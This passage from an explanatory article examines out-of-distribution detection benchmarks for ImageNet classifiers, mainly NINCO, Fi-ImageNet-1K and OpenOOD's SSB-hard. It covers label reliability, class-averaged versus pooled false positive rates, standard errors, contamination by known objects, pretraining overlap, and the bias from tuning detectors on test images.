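The vision-language models didn't train on ImageNet's labels, so they provide a partial test of whether ImageNet's training errors explain the gap. With only the known names, their average FPR was still 19 points higher on Fi-ImageNet-1K than on NINCO, so those errors can't fully explain it. For EVA-02, the difference was 48 points. Training errors could account for some of this larger gap, but the vision-language models also had less room to get worse because they did so badly on NINCO.

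A more direct test would be to remove the tayras from the "weasel" training images, retrain the network, and see whether its detector rejects more tayras.

### How far to trust the labels

The two annotators worked independently but saw the same evidence, including GPT-5.4's description of the image. GPT-5.4 is not very reliable on images like these. Volkov and colleagues found that it named the right class for only 46% of the validation images that show a single known class but were originally mislabelled. If its description misled both annotators in the same way, they would agree on a wrong verdict and the image would skip the joint review.

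As with NINCO's species names, a wrong name matters only if the object belongs to a known class. The annotators' comparison with similar known classes should catch many of those cases. Rozumnyi and colleagues don't report how often the annotators disagreed.

Outsiders can't yet check the individual decisions. Rozumnyi and colleagues promised to release the dataset once the paper was accepted, but no public release had appeared by early December 2026. Researchers can already obtain the images, which are in ImageNet's validation set, but not the list of the 655 images and their new labels.

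The ReImageNet annotations are available, so another group could repeat the review, but it might not start from the same images. The share of images with no valid label is 4.7% on the *ReImageNet* dataset page and 3.8% in the August 2026 paper by Volkov and colleagues, while Rozumnyi and colleagues started with 5.2%. Volkov and colleagues were still verifying their labels, so the figures probably come from different versions or from different ways of counting the uncertain images.

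## What a score on these sets does and does not say

The score on a test set of thousands of photographs is usually one number, such as the 27.5% FPR of the best detector on NINCO in 2023. Bitterwolf and colleagues computed that figure by averaging the FPRs for the 64 classes. Many later users instead compute a single FPR over all 5,879 photographs. According to a note in *Source code for pytorch_ood.dataset.img.ninco*, part of the pytorch-ood software library for OOD detection, users who do so should expect slightly different results.

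### Averaging by class or by photograph

The two methods weight large and small classes differently.

| NINCO class | Photographs | Weight in the class average | Weight when pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-toed amphiuma (a salamander) | 176 | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Horse hoof clam | 31 | 1.6% | 0.5% |

The 2023 winner, a vision transformer with the Mahalanobis score, accepted 121 of the amphiumas (69%) and 19 of the clams (61%). Rejecting every clam, with no other changes, would lower the class average by 1.0 point and the pooled FPR by 0.3. Rejecting every amphiuma instead would lower the class average by 1.1 points and the pooled FPR by 2.1.

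These differences partly cancel out over the whole set. Pooling the published class results lowers the winner's FPR from 27.5% to about 26.8%. The same network with MSP drops from 51.9% to about 50.3%, because MSP does badly on several small classes, which count for less after pooling. The class average seems the better summary here because it describes a typical class, and the number of photographs per class mostly reflects how many clean ones the curators had.

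Rozumnyi and colleagues reported an FPR of 16.9% on NINCO in 2026, but the drop from 27.5% doesn't measure progress exactly, partly because the new figure is pooled. They also left 1,635 photographs out of the known set, 655 of them OOD and 980 ambiguous. Their detector rejects 35% of the OOD ones. If it rejects the ambiguous ones at the same rate, about 570 of the 2,500 rejections allowed in an ordinary test would be photographs missing from the cleaned set. The ordinary threshold would then reject only about 4% of the clean images instead of 5%, so more OOD images would pass than in the cleaned test.

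Most of the improvement is probably still real, because Müller and Hein found a similar gap between EVA-02 and a model closely related to the 2023 winner under the same conditions.

Some papers define the FPR the other way round. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) counts OOD images as the positive class, so its FPR is the share of ID images that a detector wrongly flags at the threshold that catches 95% of the OOD images. In the earlier example with 20 ID and 10 OOD scores, reaching 95% requires catching all 10 OOD images. The threshold therefore has to be above 0.93, and 14 of the 20 ID images fall below it, which makes the FPR 70% instead of 40%. The AUROC is 85% under both definitions, so it is safer to compare across papers.

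### How far chance can move a score

If a detector accepts a share p of n photographs, the standard error of its FPR is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The true rate usually lies within two standard errors of the measured one.

| Result | Photographs | FPR | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse hoof clam, 2023 winner | 31 | 61% | 8.7 points |
| Two-toed amphiuma, 2023 winner | 176 | 69% | 3.5 points |
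| Fi-ImageNet-1K, EVA-02 | 655 | 65.0% | 1.9 points |
| NINCO pooled, EVA-02 | 5,879 | 16.9% | 0.5 points |

The true FPR for clams could therefore be from about 44% to 79%. The formula also assumes the photographs are independent. If one person uploaded several pictures of the same animal, they provide less information than the same number of pictures of different animals, and the real error is larger than the formula gives.

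The standard error of an FPR measured on 655 images is at most 1.95 points. Rozumnyi and colleagues checked this by drawing 1,000 random subsets of 655 images from each of the other test sets. The standard deviation of the FPR across subsets was 1.4 to 1.8 points. Chance therefore can't explain why Fi-ImageNet-1K is 17 points harder than the next hardest set.

When two detectors are tested on the same photographs, a comparison between them can be more precise than these errors suggest, because only the photographs on which they disagree matter. Suppose that, of NINCO's 5,879 photographs, 100 are wrongly accepted only by detector A and 60 only by detector B. B's FPR is then lower by 40/5,879, or 0.7 percentage points. The standard error of that difference is about √160/5,879, or 0.2 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Readers can't do this calculation from two published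 FPRs alone, because it also requires the number of photographs on which the detectors disagreed.

### No population of unknown objects

A small standard error means only that more photographs of the same 64 classes would give a similar result. It doesn't account for the choice of classes, which adds more uncertainty. The 2023 winner's FPR varies between NINCO's classes with a standard deviation of about 29 points. If the 64 classes were a random sample from a long list, the standard error of their average FPR would be 29/√64, or about 3.6 points.

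There is no complete list of unknown inputs to sample from, and Bitterwolf and colleagues chose classes for NINCO that they expected to be challenging. They doubt that a "true" distribution of unknown inputs can always be modelled or even meaningfully exists. A camera on a Galápagos beach and a food identification app will receive images of different unknown objects, and for each of them those objects will be different next year.

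The FPR in use can therefore take almost any value, depending on the mix of unknown inputs. The 2023 winner accepts 98% of the fur seals and 2% of the redbreast sunfish. Its FPR would be 88% if nine out of ten unknown animals were fur seals and the rest sunfish, and 12% if the proportions were reversed.

Even a correct FPR wouldn't tell a user how many of the accepted images are unknown, because that also depends on how often unknown objects turn up. Zhang and colleagues define the aim of detection as minimising the "open space risk". In terms of the FPR and the true positive rate (TPR), the share of known images accepted, it is

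risk = FPR / (FPR + TPR)

On NINCO, EVA-02 accepts 16.9% of unknown images when its threshold is set to accept 95% of known ones. If known and unknown images are equally common, unknown images make up 16.9/(16.9 + 95), or 15%, of all accepted images. If only one image in a hundred is unknown, the share is about 0.2%.

The 95% acceptance rate for known images may not hold in other settings either. It applies to photographs like those in ImageNet's validation set, and a detector with the same threshold could reject many more known animals in blurred night photographs. Someone who needs an error rate for a particular use has to collect known and unknown images from that setting.

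### Why results by class are more useful

Bitterwolf and colleagues propose that researchers publish the FPR for every class, along with a curve that gives, for each value x, the share of classes with an FPR of x or less. A detector with an FPR of 0% on half the classes and 55% on the other half has the same average as one with 27.5% on every class, but a different curve. The area above the curve equals the average FPR, which is the usual summary.

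Readers can use the results for individual classes to compute an average for the objects they care about. The 2023 winner's average FPR is 60% on NINCO's three marine mammals (the fur seal, the false killer whale and a bottlenose dolphin) and 12% on its five classes of octopus, cuttlefish and squid. The overall FPR of 27.5% would mislead someone studying either group.

Bitterwolf and colleagues also argue that a method's gain on most classes is stronger evidence for it than a lower average FPR, which could come from a few kinds of image that happen to suit the method. On the 2023 winner's network, Mahalanobis has a lower FPR than MSP on more than 50 of the 64 classes, though on high heels it accepts 80% of the photographs, compared with 46% for MSP.

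Standard errors within a single class are several points, so small differences there mean little. With 64 classes and eleven scores to compare, some fairly large differences will arise by chance. Class results are best for finding big failures, such as the fur seals, and for checking whether related classes show the same pattern.

### NINCO and SSB-hard in one average

Many researchers encounter NINCO through OpenOOD. In version 1.5, Zhang and colleagues grouped it with SSB-hard as the harder, near-OOD test sets for ImageNet. The far-OOD sets are the iNaturalist plants, Textures and OpenImage-O.

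The main results give the average AUROC of each group. NINCO and SSB-hard count equally in their group's average, although OpenOOD's version of SSB-hard has 49,000 images, so each NINCO photograph has about eight times the weight of an SSB-hard image. Equal weighting limits the influence of SSB-hard, but half of the average still comes from it, and 41.6% of its audited images showed a known object.

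If c is the share of images with known objects, the AUROC on the contaminated set is

measured AUROC = c × AUROC(known objects) + (1 − c) × AUROC(unknown)

The first AUROC on the right compares ordinary ID images with the contaminating ones. A detector that treats both alike gets 50%, and one that gives the contaminating images lower scores gets more than 50%. A detector can therefore do better on the benchmark by missing known objects, which can reverse a ranking, as in this invented example.

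| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| NINCO | 94.0% | 92.0% |
| SSB-hard, unknown images only | 88.0% | 86.0% |
| SSB-hard, images with known objects | 60.0% | 70.0% |
| SSB-hard, all images | 76.4% | 79.3% |
| Near-OOD average | 85.2% | 85.7% |

A is better at detecting unknown objects in both sets, yet B has the higher average.

The effect can be large. Rozumnyi and colleagues' best AUROC on SSB-hard was 92.7%, from ViM on EVA-02. To reach this figure, even if it separated every truly unknown image perfectly, ViM must have scored the images with known objects below ordinary ID images about 82% of the time.

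It is hard to say how much including SSB-hard in the near-OOD average has changed OpenOOD's published ranking. With a ResNet-50, relative Mahalanobis beats MSP by 3.5 points of AUROC on NINCO in Bitterwolf and colleagues' evaluation, but by only 1.0 point in OpenOOD's near-OOD average. SSB-hard may explain part of the difference, but the two studies also used different versions of the network, with accuracies of 80.4% and 76.2%. Zhang and colleagues publish the results for each dataset in an online table, where the NINCO column is a better basis for comparing detectors than the group average.

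OpenOOD's leaderboard, *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), went online with version 1.5 and covers more than 35 methods. Later papers have kept its near-OOD pair, including *COOkeD* (Humblot-Renaux and colleagues, 2025) and a paper by Dai and colleagues (2026). Krumpl (2026) extends a copy of OpenOOD with 56 ImageNet networks and two more groups of test images, one of handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing, and the other of NINCO's artificial unit tests. These additions broaden the evaluation but don't remove the known objects from SSB-hard.

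### Unknown to whom?

Fur seals are not an ImageNet-1K class, but a network may have learned about them from other training data. To find out how common this is, Bitterwolf and colleagues ran a classifier trained on ImageNet-21K on the images in each NINCO class and looked at its eight most common predictions for that class. They concluded that 55 of the 64 classes overlap with ImageNet-21K, though some of the matches are loose. For example, two kinds of cyanobacteria match only "microorganism". The nine classes that don't overlap include cupcakes, fireworks and high heels.

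If pretraining helps mainly because the pretraining data include test classes, it should help more on the 55 included classes than on the other nine. The table shows how many percentage points pretraining on ImageNet-21K lowered the average FPR by. A negative number means the FPR rose.

| Network | MSP, 9 classes without overlap | MSP, 55 with overlap | Mahalanobis, 9 without overlap | Mahalanobis, 55 with overlap |
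|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | 13.5 | 18.3 | 24.9 | 33.8 |
| Swin V2 | 6.1 | 20.9 | 18.8 | −1.8 |
| ConvNeXt | 12.7 | 18.3 | 28.3 | 14.2 |
| BiT | 4.5 | 12.1 | 42.3 | 32.1 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 14.1 | 14.6 | 3.5 | −1.1 |
| DeiT3 | −2.5 | 6.8 | 16.3 | 9.1 |

Bitterwolf and colleagues found that pretraining did not have a substantially different effect on the overlapping classes and the other nine. That is fair for the results as a whole, but the pattern depends on the score. With MSP, pretraining helped more on the overlapping classes for all six networks, as would be expected from prior exposure. With Mahalanobis, it helped more on the other nine classes for five of the six networks.

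Nine classes are too few to settle the question, since one or two unusual ones can change the average by several points, and all six networks are tested on the same nine. Still, the table makes it unlikely that prior exposure explains the whole benefit. A direct test would be to remove the 55 overlapping classes from ImageNet-21K, pretrain a network on the rest and compare its FPR with that of a network pretrained on everything.

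Models trained on images from the web have probably seen all 64 classes, since donuts, scissors and fur seals are all common online. This is consistent with Rozumnyi and colleagues' finding that vision-language models given the true labels wrongly accepted very few NINCO images.

OpenOOD treats this kind of exposure differently from deliberate training on unknown objects. Some methods train a detector on extra images labelled as outliers, and Zhang and colleagues require the classes of those images to differ from the test classes. They say that overlap between the two in the first version of OpenOOD turned the task into ordinary supervised classification. For ImageNet-1K, they leave out such methods altogether, partly because suitable images without overlap are hard to find. But they allow large pretrained models such as CLIP and DINOv2, even though nobody filtered the test classes out of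 those models' training data.

NINCO's labels are still correct when a model has seen the same kinds of objects in training. A fur seal is outside the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and a detector that uses earlier knowledge to reject it is working correctly. But a low false positive rate (FPR) from a web-trained model shows that it can distinguish familiar things from each other, and is weaker evidence that it can detect things it has never seen, such as a new product or a rare defect in a machine part.

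Humblot-Renaux and colleagues argue that researchers usually evaluate CLIP-based detectors within CLIP's "comfort zone" of everyday photographs, so they also tested CLIP on satellite images and close-ups of textures, holding out some classes of each as unknowns. On the textures, CLIP without further training was very poor at detecting the held-out classes. A ResNet-18, a small network trained on the known textures, did much better. Good results on ImageNet and NINCO therefore don't guarantee good results in a specialised field, even for a model trained on a large part of the web.

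### Choosing a detector on the test images

A score also looks better than it should if researchers use the test images to choose the detector. Suppose 21 detectors are equally good and their results differ only by chance. If those results were independent, the lowest measured FPR would average about 1.9 standard errors below the true FPR. That is about 1 percentage point on the whole of NINCO, 3.5 on Fi-ImageNet-1K and 16 on the clam class. The real effect is smaller, because detectors tested on the same photographs tend to make the same mistakes.

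Detectors also differ in which objects they handle well. If a detector does well on the classes in a test set, adding more photographs of those classes won't remove that advantage. In Rozumnyi and colleagues' comparison of 15 test sets, seven different scores had the lowest FPR on at least one set. With the best score for each set, the FPR on Fi-ImageNet-1K is 16.8 points higher than on any of the full-size older sets. With relative Mahalanobis++ on every set, Fi-ImageNet-1K is still harder, but the gap is 12.0 points, so the choice of scores accounts for almost five points of the difference.

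Many scores have their own settings, such as the level at which ReAct caps large features. Zhang and colleagues criticise earlier work for choosing these settings on the test images. For tuning on ImageNet, OpenOOD sets aside 5,000 of the 50,000 validation images as known examples and 1,763 images from OpenImage-O as unknown ones. Its software tries different settings on these images, then runs the test with those that gave the highest AUROC. The unknown classes used for tuning don't overlap with those in the test.

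This procedure keeps NINCO out of the tuning. But because OpenImage-O is much easier than NINCO, a setting that works well on OpenImage-O may not be the best for fur seals and newts. That can make a detector look worse on NINCO than it would with better settings, which is a safer error than overstating its performance.

A researcher who tries ten methods and publishes the one that does best on NINCO has tuned on the test set, even if the software chose each method's settings on separate validation images. NINCO has been public since 2023, and its photographs and class names are free to download, so this risk grows with each new method. Researchers can reduce it by fixing the network, score and settings in advance and reporting results for that one combination on every test set, including a new one they didn't use to design it.
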